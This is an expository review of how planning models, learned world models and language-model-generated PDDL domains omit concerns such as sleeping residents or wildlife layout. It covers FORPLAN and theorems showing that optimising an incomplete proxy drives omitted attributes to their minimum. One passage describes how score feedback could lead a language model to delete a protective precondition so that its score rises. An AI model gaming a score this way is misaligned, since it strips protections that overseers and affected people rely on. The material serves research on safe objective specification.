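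Ho and colleagues tested the theory by having people steer a dot through mazes with obstacles. In the first experiment, 161 participants each completed 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each of the seven obstacles. The theory predicted these ratings. In a later test, 78 participants had to recall where obstacles had been, including some that were far from the best path but important for choosing it. The theory contributed more to explaining recall than any of the ten alternatives, which included distance-based and visual explanations. These results are good evidence that people leave out what doesn't help them plan. In the mazes, though, obstacles mattered only because they blocked the way, so the experiments did not test whether people also leave out harm to others.

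*What Is Worth Representing?* extends the question to a model that keeps growing. In this September 2026 paper, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that builds a model for each environment and keeps a library of reusable parts, such as features and actions. They propose to value a part by how much it expands the agent's future ability to model and plan. When there are too many possible parts and goals to list, they estimate the value of a candidate σ as

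value of σ = q × (sum of the increases in success rate on sampled goals) − λ × (cost of representing σ)

where q is the estimated chance that σ is valid and λ sets the weight of the cost. The sample contains goals that the agent can't currently achieve but that σ might unlock.

Suppose the candidate is residents-asleep, with q = 0.9 and a weighted cost of 0.2. If the sample includes the goal "deliver the parcel at night without waking anyone", and the feature raises success from 0 to 1, its value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the agent keeps it. If every sampled goal is only about parcels, its value is −0.2 and the agent rejects it. Task scoping returns to the full model for each task, but this agent has no full model, so a rejected feature may stay lost for longer. Between environments, the agent also removes parts that are redundant or too specific to one task. But a feature that today's delivery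 doesn't need can survive if it helps with other goals.

Dai and colleagues also asked 70 people to work out causal rules in an alchemy game, choosing at each step whether to observe coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine observations were noisier, and medium detail was enough for the goals. Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time overall, and this share rose from 35% to 46% over the tasks. Those who chose it more often tended to achieve more goals, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.24). The goals that the experimenters set determined how much detail was enough.

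Language models can also simplify a planning model to suit a purpose written in ordinary English. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a PDDL domain, a problem, a short description and a purpose, and asked for a simpler domain and problem. One kind of simplification removes a parameter, such as the view from the room-booking action in a hotel-booking domain, along with the associated fluents and types. Another kind combines alternatives. Booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb both become "book accommodation", so a traveller can no longer ask for one and not the other in the simpler domain.

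GPT-4o made almost no errors when removing parameters, but more when combining actions or sequences of actions. It was also better at simplifying actions than the associated fluents, which is worrying here because concerns depend on fluents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. Still, a manager can easily extend a purpose written in English by adding "and keep track of who is asleep" or a user's broader preferences. The researchers checked the results with validation software and human experts, but did not formally verify them. Even a formal proof would not show whether the stated purpose included everything people cared about.

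### Correct predictions and adequate models

Planning researchers have a standard for good abstractions called soundness. Banihashemi and colleagues explain that if a sound abstract model implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some condition, the detailed model must contain a way to carry out that sequence and achieve the same condition.

Many familiar models fail this test. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, show that simple ways of abstracting a solvable problem can produce a model with no solution, or one whose solutions fail in the real world. In other cases, STRIPS-like languages can't express the abstract model.

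Srivastava's *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions* uses the example of the blocks world, a classic benchmark in which a robot rearranges blocks on a table. The usual model implies that the robot can pick up any block with nothing on top of it. But on a crowded table, a real gripper may be unable to reach a block without hitting its neighbours. The model would be sound if the gripper were infinitely thin, or if it were an electromagnet hanging from a very high ceiling. Adding probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the model would have to consider every set of objects the robot might knock over each time it moved its hand.

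Srivastava's remedy is to mark the imprecise parts of the abstract model and fetch information from a more accurate model when the search needs it. He reports that this produced a competitive planner for robots that must choose both their tasks and movements.

A sound model's predictions can be trusted, but the model may still be inadequate for the people it affects. The original care-home model is sound because it predicts its own features correctly, and it has no feature for sleep, so it cannot make a false prediction about it. An unsound model can still protect people. If an engineer falsely wrote that the corridor was blocked, the robot would always take the passage and the residents would sleep.

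The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily engineers can detect them. A gripper that hits a neighbouring block often fails to pick up its target, and that failure appears in the robot's logs. A robot that wakes a resident still reaches the desk after four minutes, as predicted, so its logs contain no error for an engineer to investigate. In terms of the expressibility test, soundness requires the model's record to be accurate, while adequacy also requires it to be enough to settle the concern.

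### Restoring detail where it matters

Planners can also restore detail selectively. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies models that keep all their features but ignore some possible outcomes of actions. For example, a delivery robot on a pavement might have a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast. If its reduced model keeps only the most likely outcome, a robot that does slide has no plan for being in the street and has to stop there to compute one.

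Their method requires a description, in terms of the model's features, of the states in which replanning would be unsafe. A program explores the problem with random walks and uses thirty samples to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state from each state. Where that chance is at least 25%, the planner considers every outcome of an action, and elsewhere it considers only the most likely one. It has to consider the other outcomes before the robot reaches an unsafe state, because once the robot is in the street, it's too late to plan around the slide.

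The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones on 16 problems involving electric-car charging, a racetrack and sailing. The first simpler method always kept only the most likely outcome, and the second always kept two outcomes. The selective method landed in unsafe states without a plan less often than the first on every problem, and it matched or beat the second on 14. In one sailing problem, this happened an average of 51.4 times with the first method and zero times with the selective one. The selective method's policies were 0.3% to 17% worse than the optimum, compared with 9% to 88% for the first method. On every problem, planning took less time than with the full model, by between 21% and over 99%.

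The same idea could apply to features, though the experiments did not test this. The care-home planner could use a small model for most of the building and, near the bedrooms, add the clock, the doors and the residents' sleep. The manager would only have to say that the robot should take care there, without explaining how noise travels or who sleeps lightly. But the small model would have to keep the robot's position so that the planner could switch models in the right place, and the full model would already have to include the residents' sleep.

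Somebody also has to identify the risky places beforehand. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that future systems could learn them from samples or human demonstrations. In their experiments, the researchers supplied the warning signs, such as a wall or pothole ahead on the racetrack, or a car with little time left before departure. If the care home's list included only stairs and wet floors, the planner would use the small model in the corridor and take the four-minute route.

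## How people, learning systems and language models write domain models

Trimming a fuller model can only keep or drop features that its author included. A concern can be lost earlier, while a person, a learning algorithm or a language model is writing that fuller model. In a well-documented example from forestry, US planners spent much of the 1980s scheduling timber harvests with a model that held almost no information about where the cuts would be.

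### FORPLAN and the position of trees

The National Forest Management Act of 1976 requires the US Forest Service to write a long-term plan for each national forest, balancing timber with grazing, recreation, water and wildlife. In December 1979 the Service chose the computer program FORPLAN as its main tool for analysing these plans. FORPLAN uses linear programming, which means it maximises a weighted sum of its variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

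The Office of Technology Assessment's *Forest Service Planning* (1992), written for the US Congress, explains how planners used it. They first divided a forest into analysis areas, each consisting of land with similar soils, trees and costs. For each area they listed the available prescriptions, such as clearcutting the trees and letting the land reseed itself, and estimated the costs and yields of each prescription over 100 years or more. In simplified form, the variable xᵢⱼ is the number of acres in area i that receive prescription j, and the program solves

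maximise Σ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = Aᵢ for every area i

Here vᵢⱼ is the value per acre of everything the prescription yields, minus its costs, with future amounts discounted to the present, and Aᵢ is the size of the area. Other constraints use the same variables. If each acre yields hᵢⱼₜ of timber in decade t, the total harvest is Hₜ = Σ hᵢⱼₜxᵢⱼ, and the legal requirement that harvests never decline becomes Hₜ₊₁ ≥ Hₜ. A wildlife constraint might require at least 50,000 acres of old trees in every decade.

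The acres in an analysis area did not have to be next to each other, and in FORPLAN's first version an analyst could not specify whether they were. The program could therefore set how much of each area to cut, but not where the cuts would be relative to one another.

A small example shows what this leaves out. Suppose an analysis area is a nine-by-nine square of 10-acre cells, and the plan is to cut nine cells, or 90 acres. A bird nests only in uncut cells that do not touch a cut cell, even diagonally. If loggers cut a three-by-three block in one corner, they spoil the seven cells around it and leave 65 cells, or 650 acres, for the bird. If they instead divide the square into nine three-by-three blocks and cut the centre cell of each, every remaining cell touches a cut one, so the bird has nowhere to nest. Both layouts leave 720 acres uncut and have the same xᵢⱼ, so no constraint on acres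 can allow one and forbid the other.

A planner who wanted to guarantee the bird 400 acres could still write a conservative constraint. In the worst layout, each cut makes nine cells unusable for the bird, the cut cell and its eight neighbours. Four cuts leave 450 acres and five leave 360, so the constraint would have to limit cutting to 40 acres. With a map, the planner could cut 250 acres as a five-by-five block of cells in one corner and still leave the bird 450.

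FORPLAN's second version let analysts specify spatial relations among analysis areas. But specifying these relations made the program much larger and more expensive to run, and analysts could examine only a few layouts. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that the lack of spatial detail led FORPLAN to overestimate what a forest could produce, since foresters have to make local adjustments that the program cannot include.

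### What wildlife became in the forest plans

FORPLAN's objective counted uses and outputs, all priced in dollars. Undisturbed ecosystems, endangered species and scenery could enter only as constraints. A constraint gives the program no reason to go beyond the minimum. If the minimum is 50,000 acres of old forest, a plan that provides exactly that much and earns one extra dollar from timber beats a plan that provides 60,000. Analysts could calculate how much each constraint reduced a plan's dollar value, but this was slow and expensive, and they rarely did it.

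Planners also needed something measurable to stand for wildlife. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a review of 20 forest plans, which found that 60% used the share of the forest in each tree-age class as a stand-in for animal diversity. The reviewers judged that such measures did not respond to differences in how the forest was managed.

Regulations also required the managers of every forest to choose indicator species, whose numbers would represent the condition of many others. Managers of the Chequamegon National Forest in Wisconsin recognised 25 types of ecological community but chose only 15 indicators. They put all young and mature hardwoods in one class, with the ruffed grouse as the indicator. A young stand of red oak and red maple, a stand of sugar maples of all ages, and a mixture of basswood and yellow birch therefore counted as the same. This is the same failure as rounding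 both 0.1 and 0.9 metres up to 1. The managers chose the muskellunge, a game fish, as the indicator for warm-water habitats. The state stocked the lakes with muskellunge, so their numbers were a poor guide to how the managers were treating the water.

The rule against declining harvests gave old forests some protection that its wording does not mention. In western forests with a lot of old timber, planners often used harvest rules of this kind in place of restrictions they wanted for environmental, social or political reasons. Judged only by what the model contained, the rule looked wasteful, because the Forest Service found that relaxing it could increase every use and output without harming long-term timber growth. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought relaxing it might be politically impossible because it stood in for other values. Before removing an apparently pointless constraint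 from a model, an engineer should find out whether it protects something the model leaves out.

FORPLAN could also lack an action. Clearcutting produces stands of trees that are all the same age, while the main alternative keeps trees of many ages together. Foresters had no comparable yield data for mixed-age management, so FORPLAN was biased towards clearcutting. The 1976 Act allows clearcutting only where it is the best method, and planners cannot establish that with a program that has no proper description of the alternative.

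These gaps go back to FORPLAN's origins in Timber RAM, a 1971 program for scheduling harvests, and its more sophisticated successor. Critics thought even the successor had little to offer beyond timber. A rival program, the Resource Capability System, organised land by watershed and tracked how particular sites would respond to management. It never won wide acceptance, partly because it emphasised watersheds and scheduled timber poorly. FORPLAN borrowed some of its features but kept the basic structure of a harvest schedule.

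### The case for FORPLAN and a later repair

FORPLAN's defenders point out that no person could compare thousands of combinations of land and treatment, and that checking a harvest schedule over a century requires a computer. They also argue that most disputes about national forests concern trees, so it makes sense to start with a model built around trees. Hydrologists, biologists and landscape architects had to express their concerns in the same terms as the foresters, which made it harder for any one profession to impose its own aims. In Victoria, Australia, a FORPLAN model that tracked hollow trees as possible nest sites relied on unrealistic assumptions, but building it also drew attention to how little data planners had on old and mixed-species forests.

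The argument for using a computer is strong, but it supports any program that can schedule harvests, including one with a map. The argument about sharing a model holds only for concerns that specialists could express in it. A biologist who cared about the layout of cuts had to express that concern in acres, which left out the layout. Outsiders could do little about this. K. Norman Johnson, the program's principal author, called FORPLAN "a formidable roadblock" to anyone who wanted to push the forests in a new direction, because it was hard to understand, with complex options and uses that varied greatly from forest to forest.

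In *Natural Resource Land Management Planning Using Large-Scale Linear Programs*, Kent, Bare and colleagues (1991) reviewed nine years of experience with FORPLAN. They concluded that the system worked technically but that troublesome issues remained, including conflicts over competing uses of land. Their most important recommendation was that the Forest Service specify FORPLAN's role in forest planning more clearly. Leaving birds out of the model does less harm if the program is used only to estimate how much timber a forest can sustain than if it is used to determine the plan.

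Foresters later added the missing map, but only after the optimisation. In *Linking linear programming and spatial simulation models to predict landscape effects*, Gustafson, Roberts and Leefers (2006) used a linear program, Spectrum, to schedule harvests under several proposed plans for a national forest in Wisconsin. A simulator, HARVEST, placed each schedule's cuts on a map, and they then measured the resulting habitat. Plans that cut less timber had more forest interior and less edge. The alternatives had more of both interior and edge habitat than the current plan, but their average patch of same-aged trees was generally smaller.

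The spatial differences between the alternatives were modest in this forest, so a planner who compared them by timber volume alone might have ranked them in much the same order, but nobody could have known that without the maps. In the 81-cell example, the linear program specifies only that loggers should cut 90 acres, so what happens to the bird depends on where the simulator's rules place the nine cuts. The repair can reveal a bad result on the map, but somebody still has to work out which change to the schedule would improve it.

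### What learned models keep

A learning system builds its model from recorded experience, so nobody has to choose the features one by one. Researchers call a model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions a world model. One component compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state, zₜ. Another predicts the next state, and often the reward, from zₜ and a proposed action.

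Klassen and colleagues suggest that learned models could help planners avoid side effects. When people write a model and a goal together, they may include only the effects that bear on the goal. A model learned for general use might have a much larger vocabulary, with features for side effects that nobody thought to mention. A planner could then avoid those effects without being told to, for example by changing as few features as possible.

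This can work in the care home. In the original model, each route changes one fluent outside the goal, so the two tie. If a learned model also includes residents-asleep, the corridor route changes two at night and the passage route still changes one, so a planner that minimises changes takes the passage. But a large vocabulary also records changes that don't matter. If going through the passage switches on three lights that stay on, that route changes four fluents, and the planner takes the corridor instead. The larger vocabulary lets the model express the concern for sleeping residents, but someone still has to specify how much it matters.

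Klassen and colleagues argue that a system that learns its vocabulary from images has to keep features that describe possible side effects, as well as those that people are likely to mention in goals. They call for more effort to learn effects that are irrelevant to the immediate objective, and warn that otherwise safety methods "will be inadequate on learned representations".

Some successful training methods, such as MuZero's, teach a system to predict rewards, values and its own choices without reconstructing what it observes. MuZero uses these predictions to plan by searching through possible futures. What such a model preserves depends largely on its rewards, tasks and search targets. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to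 the same predicted reward and still differ in something the system needs to know to choose a safe action. If a care-home robot earned reward only for fast deliveries, training like MuZero's would give it no reason to distinguish a sleeping ward from a waking one.

Training a model to predict camera images preserves more, but it favours features that cover many pixels. For example, a bedroom door left ajar might change 20 pixels, while sunlight on the corridor floor changes 3,000 pixels by the same amount. If both vary equally often and the internal state has room for only one of them, minimising the average pixel error keeps the sunlight. The predicted images would look almost perfect, even though the state omits whether the door is ajar, which is the more useful fact for a robot trying not to wake anyone.

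Wang and colleagues point out that a planner may report no violations and still be unsafe, because its model omits the relevant event. Some systems train a policy on imaginary experience generated by a world model, then run the policy without the model. The policy can retain the model's omissions and other biases. An engineer investigating complaints from the care home would then have no domain file in which to add a fluent for sleep, and would have to change the model and retrain the policy.

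How often this happens in practice is unclear. The survey covers 163 works, but Wang and colleagues note that few studies trace an error all the way from a prediction to its consequences. They propose a test for one part of that path. It compares two models, M and M′, by the safety-relevant relations they produce among candidate plans, such as which plans are feasible and which is safest:

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if any of these relations differ, and 0 if they are all the same

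DCE stands for decision-critical error. If M includes the residents' sleep and M′ does not, M ranks the passage as safer at night while M′ ranks the routes as equal, so the result is 1. If both models leave sleep out, the result is 0. The comparison can expose a harmful omission only when one model includes what the other leaves out.

### From a description to a planning model

Language models can write a domain model from a description in ordinary English, usually one action at a time. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*.

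1. The language model receives a description of one action and writes the action in PDDL, along with the predicates it uses. (A predicate is a template for fluents, such as "asleep" applied to any resident.)
2. A parser checks the syntax and returns any error message, and the language model tries again.
3. The prompt for the next action lists the predicates so far and instructs the language model to prefer these, creating new ones only when necessary.
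4. Once every action is complete, a program assembles the actions and predicates into a domain.

*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure for drones. Its prompts lead the language model through a series of questions about each action: which objects it involves, what must be true of each object beforehand, and how each object changes.

Both procedures add features to the model because an action needs them. The description of a corridor trip might mention the robot, the corridor and the battery, and the questions would then draw out conditions and effects for those three. A language model might add the residents from its general knowledge, but the instruction to reuse existing predicates makes this less likely.

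Translating text into an optimisation model like FORPLAN involves similar choices. The language model names the variables and writes the objective and constraints as formulas over them. If it omits a constraint, the solver returns an optimal solution to the problem without that constraint and gives no error message.

### When the user does state the concern

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested whether language models respect a constraint in the prompt. Their benchmark, CoPE, uses two simple domains. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and in CoinCollector, an agent searches a house for a coin. For each domain, annotators wrote 100 constraints, averaging about 16 words, and paired each with a suitable problem. Some constraints changed the starting position or the goal. Others restricted what could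 happen along the way, for example by limiting the height of every stack.

The language models either wrote a plan directly or wrote a formal model that a solver could use to find one. The researchers tried several notations for the model, including ordinary PDDL and PDDL 3.0, which has built-in support for constraints. A program then checked each plan against a correct PDDL model that accounted for the added constraint.

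Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Performance fell by around 30% even for the strongest language model tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash. In a version of BlocksWorld with 50 blocks, constraints cut the scores of the better DeepSeek models by more than half. Another version replaced every meaningful name in BlocksWorld with a nonsense word. Language models that wrote formal models still did well on this version, but adding constraints reduced their scores by at least two-thirds.

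Besides omissions, these failures included syntax errors in some formal models and directly written plans that broke the original rules of the domain. But when the language models could revise their code after an error message, the remaining mistakes were mainly about meaning. In ordinary PDDL, the most common mistakes included omitting or incorrectly writing predicates that the constraint required. Under one constraint, whenever the arm moves the red block, it must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. To enforce this, the domain needs a fluent that records whether the yellow block is due to move, much as the care home needed corridor-used-tonight. A language model that only rearranges the existing predicates cannot express the rule. Huang and colleagues had expected PDDL 3.0 to help with constraints on states, but it did worst on them, and a missing or misused constraints section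 was a common mistake.

A correct plan doesn't prove that the formal model contains the constraint, since a plan can satisfy a rule by luck. A care-home model that omits the residents would still produce quiet deliveries if the passage were the faster route. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 samples, found no lucky plans and called the rate negligible. But finding none in 20 would not be surprising even if the true rate were as high as 10%.

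These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. CoPE also tests only constraints that someone has written down. If the care-home manager never mentions the residents' sleep, a language model would have to identify the concern as well as translate it.

### Feedback from a reference domain

Researchers can improve a generated domain by comparing it with a reference domain that an expert wrote for the same description. Oswald and colleagues measure the similarity of the two by exchanging plans between them:

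score = ½ × (share of the reference's plans that work in the generated domain + share of the generated domain's plans that work in the reference)

The two parts of the score detect different mistakes. In a reference domain for the care home, for example, the robot might start with a flat battery and have to charge before moving. A language model might write the charging action but not make a charged battery a precondition for moving. The reference domain's plan, which includes charging, would then work in the generated domain, but the generated domain's plan would skip charging and fail in the reference domain. With one plan from each domain, the score would be ½ × (1 + 0) = 50%.

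Oswald and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback. One uses landmarks. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every valid plan. Charging is a landmark in the reference, so the language model receives a message that its plan should have included charging, and it can then add the missing precondition. The other kind of feedback comes from running the reference's plans in the generated domain, and it reports the first impossible action or a goal the plan fails to reach.

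The experiments covered three language models and eight domains, including new ones that no language model could have seen in training. Each combination of language model, domain and method was run 20 times, with the feedback methods limited to 15 rounds per run. The table compares runs without feedback to runs that received one randomly chosen landmark message per round.

| Language model | Average score, no feedback | Average score, landmarks | Perfect runs of 160, no feedback | Perfect runs of 160, landmarks |
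|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 54% | 71% | 17 | 35 |
| gpt-5-nano | 46% | 61% | 30 | 42 |
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 48% | 13 | 22 |

Feedback clearly helped, but most runs still ended with an imperfect domain. With both kinds of feedback and a search over which message to send, gpt-5-mini produced a perfect domain in 34 of 160 runs, including at least one for each of the eight descriptions. Combining the two kinds didn't always beat using one, and on some domains choosing messages at random worked better than searching.

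Missing preconditions are a likely cause of the remaining errors, judging by the drone study. In its 30 domains, the reference's plans worked in the generated domains more often than the generated plans worked in the reference. Missing preconditions would produce this pattern, as in the flat-battery example, although Huang and colleagues do not attribute it to them. With their best method, a solver found plans for 95% of the problems, but this figure may overstate the quality of the domains because leaving out a precondition makes a problem easier to solve.

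The same study counted eight kinds of syntax error, such as adding a true-or-false predicate to a number. DeepSeek-Chat made 62 of these errors when the prompt supplied only two examples of the format, and 15 with the full method. A syntax checker cannot detect a missing precondition, because an action without it is still valid PDDL.

### Why a reference cannot reveal its own omissions

Suppose the care home's reference domain includes the battery but not the residents. A generated domain that also omits the residents can score 100%. Its score would be the same whether or not passing wheels woke them, because it is calculated only from the two domains and their plans, which contain no information about sleep.

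A generated domain that does include the residents can't score higher than 100%, and it may score lower. If the language model adds the fact that entering the corridor wakes people, but makes no other action depend on it, the same plans work in both domains and the score stays at 100%. But the language model might also allow the robot to enter the corridor only if the fluent residents-awake is true. The problem files, which an expert wrote for the reference, don't list this fluent, so the planner treats it as false and the robot can't enter the corridor. Only one of the reference's two routes, the passage, then works in the generated domain. The passage is also the generated domain's only route, and it works in the reference. The score is therefore ½ × (½ + 1) = 75%, lower than the 100% for the domain that leaves the residents out.

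Feedback could then lead the language model to remove the protection. Running the reference's corridor plan in the generated domain would produce a message that the robot cannot enter the corridor because a precondition is false. The simplest way for the language model to make the plan run is to delete that precondition. A second language model reviewing the domain might flag the omission, but the score would rise to 100%.

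CoPE avoids this problem for the constraints it covers, because the annotators wrote each one into both the prompt and the correct model. It can detect when a language model leaves out one of those 200 constraints, but not when it leaves out a concern the annotators never considered. Klassen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the standard planning-competition benchmarks, which assume that the states and goals are complete, and call for benchmarks designed to expose safety problems. For the care home, a tester could include the residents in the correct model but leave them out of the description. The language model would get a perfect score only if it added the residents even though the description didn't mention them.

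## What optimisation does to an omitted quantity

An objective that omits the residents' sleep gives the care-home planner no reason to disturb them. If both routes took 4 minutes, the planner might choose either. It always takes the corridor because the quiet route takes 2 minutes longer and its objective counts minutes. Optimisation works against an omitted quantity when protecting that quantity uses up something the objective counts.

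The effect is clearest when a planner can adjust amounts a little at a time. Suppose the care-home manager uses a planner to divide 12 hours of staff time a day between deliveries, cleaning and keeping residents company. Each activity is worth the square root of its hours, so the first hour is worth more than the fourth. The best division is 4 hours each, for a total value of √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. But the planner optimises a proxy that includes only deliveries and cleaning.

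| Deliveries | Cleaning | Company | Proxy objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Every row has a higher proxy score than the one above it, so the planner chooses the bottom row. Removing the first three hours of company lowers the true value by 0.31, and removing the last hour lowers it by another 0.79. A planner that searched less thoroughly and stopped one row earlier would do much less harm.

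The planner can do this without a feature for company, as long as it has access to the hours. The manager could protect the residents' share with a conservative constraint, giving the planner 8 hours instead of 12, but the planner could then never use an hour set aside for company, even when nobody wanted it.

### The theorems on omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) investigates when this pattern must occur. In the paper's model, a state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person values. The lowest possible value of attribute i is bᵢ. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C increases with every attribute. In the staffing example, C(s) = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − 12 and every bᵢ is zero.

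The person's true utility U(s) also increases with every attribute. The robot's proxy objective increases with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the others. All three functions are continuous. The robot moves continuously through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value, and the results hold for any optimisation algorithm that behaves this way.

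Theorem 1 concerns a robot that settles down:

if the state converges to s\*, then s\*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits

To see why, suppose an omitted attribute is above its minimum at s\*. Lowering it slightly leaves room within the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so s\* didn't maximise the proxy.

A constraint on an omitted attribute only raises its minimum. If the manager requires at least 3 hours of company, the planner provides exactly 3. Similarly, nothing in FORPLAN's objective rewarded keeping more old forest than its constraints required.

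Reaching the minimum isn't always a serious loss. If company were worth only a tenth of the square root of its hours, the best division would score 4.91, barely more than the 4.90 from dropping company altogether. Theorem 2 identifies when the harm can become as large as you like. It states that these two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
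2. For every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

A compact set is bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads outside it. The first condition therefore describes a world in which every sufficiently extreme change is either infeasible or bad. The minimums bᵢ appear only in the second condition.

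*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which the loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. If neither attribute can go below zero, optimisation ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility in a world that started at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, optimisation would give up those 100 further units of beauty to raise happiness by 0.07, to 4.32, and true utility would fall to about −95.7.

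Diminishing returns and rising costs both tend to produce worlds like this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine them in a quantity called sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The first condition of Theorem 2 holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, and the cost of raising an attribute never becomes negligible.

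True utility can rise for a while before it falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16, and optimises a proxy containing only the first two attributes. It could first improve to (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20, before ending at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), worth 14.1. Someone who evaluated the system at its peak would conclude that the proxy was working. Whichever pair of attributes the proxy contained, true utility eventually fell below its starting value.

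### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant. The staffing planner could then move hours between deliveries and cleaning but not take any from company. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But a planner can check its effect only on quantities in its model, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it's hard to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

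The other remedy is for a person to check on the robot regularly and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees very little, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

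The person can then choose a proxy that counts only the attributes that are currently most sensitive. Suppose the staff start with 1 hour of deliveries, 1 of cleaning and 10 of company, worth 5.16. The sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16, so a proxy that counts only deliveries and cleaning is a good choice for now. It leads to the equal split, worth 6, where all three sensitivities are 0.25. The person has to stop the planner there, or it will continue to (6, 6, 0), which is worse than the starting point. This method works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.

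Combining the remedies guarantees the best feasible state. At each check, the person chooses a proxy containing the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. From (1, 4, 7), the planner would move 3 hours from company to deliveries and reach the equal split in one round. The proofs for all these remedies also assume that utility has no increasing returns and that costs don't grow more slowly as attributes increase.

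Neth objects that choosing these proxies requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, when people use proxies because they can't measure those things. More modestly, he suggests stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse. That requires knowing only the direction of change, but even this can be hard to judge, since harm may appear late or have some other cause. If residents became withdrawn a month after the planner cut the time they had company, the manager might blame the winter.

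### When leaving something out does little harm

Theorem 1 assumes that every attribute draws on a common budget. If volunteers provided 4 hours of company, the planner couldn't reassign their time and would still give deliveries and cleaning 6 hours each, for a total value of 4.90 + 2 = 6.90. Similarly, the care-home robot's daytime trips along the corridor take nothing from residents who are awake anyway.

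An omitted quantity can also rise with one that the proxy includes. Suppose cleaners chat with residents, so that every hour of cleaning provides half an hour of company. Six hours of cleaning then provide 3 hours of company, and the total is 4.90 + 1.73 = 6.63, higher than the original best of 6. But Neth warns that optimisation can break such correlations, and Theorem 1 suggests how. If talking slows the cleaning, a planner that can choose the cleaners' timetable will schedule the bedrooms for when the residents are at lunch, and the cleaning will no longer provide company.

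The conditions of Theorem 2 limit its scope. The second guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In Neth's example, a world that starts at (2, 2) improves from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't go below zero. The first condition also rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover the staffing example, where value is never below zero.

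Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires some omitted attribute to be above its minimum now and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum to be worse than the present. If this condition holds and optimisation converges, Theorem 1 implies that the result will be worse than doing nothing. The staffing example satisfies the condition, because the equal split is worth 6 and no division without company is worth more than 4.90. If the staff currently wasted half their time and spent 2 hours on each activity, the present would be worth only 4.24, so the condition would fail and optimising even the incomplete objective would improve matters.

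The manager can therefore ask, of anything she knows the objective leaves out, whether the best possible day with none of it would be worse than today. She can't tell from either theorem how long the decline would take. Neth adds that events outside the optimiser's control might prevent the decline, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that.

### Proxies that include every attribute

A proxy can also fail without leaving anything out. Neth notes that it might use all the right features with the wrong weights, or use features that are only correlated with what people value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute that people value but may trade one attribute for another at different rates than people would.

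They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it without limit brings the expected true value to η or lower, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. For a bounded set of feasible states, they prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if the true value is η or lower at some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

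In the staffing example, spending all 12 hours on deliveries is on this frontier, and its true value is √12 ≈ 3.46. Consider the proxy

1.01 × deliveries + cleaning + company

The objective counts all three activities and weights them almost equally. But each hour moved to deliveries raises its value by 0.01, so the planner moves every hour there. The result is worse than the 4.90 from omitting company.

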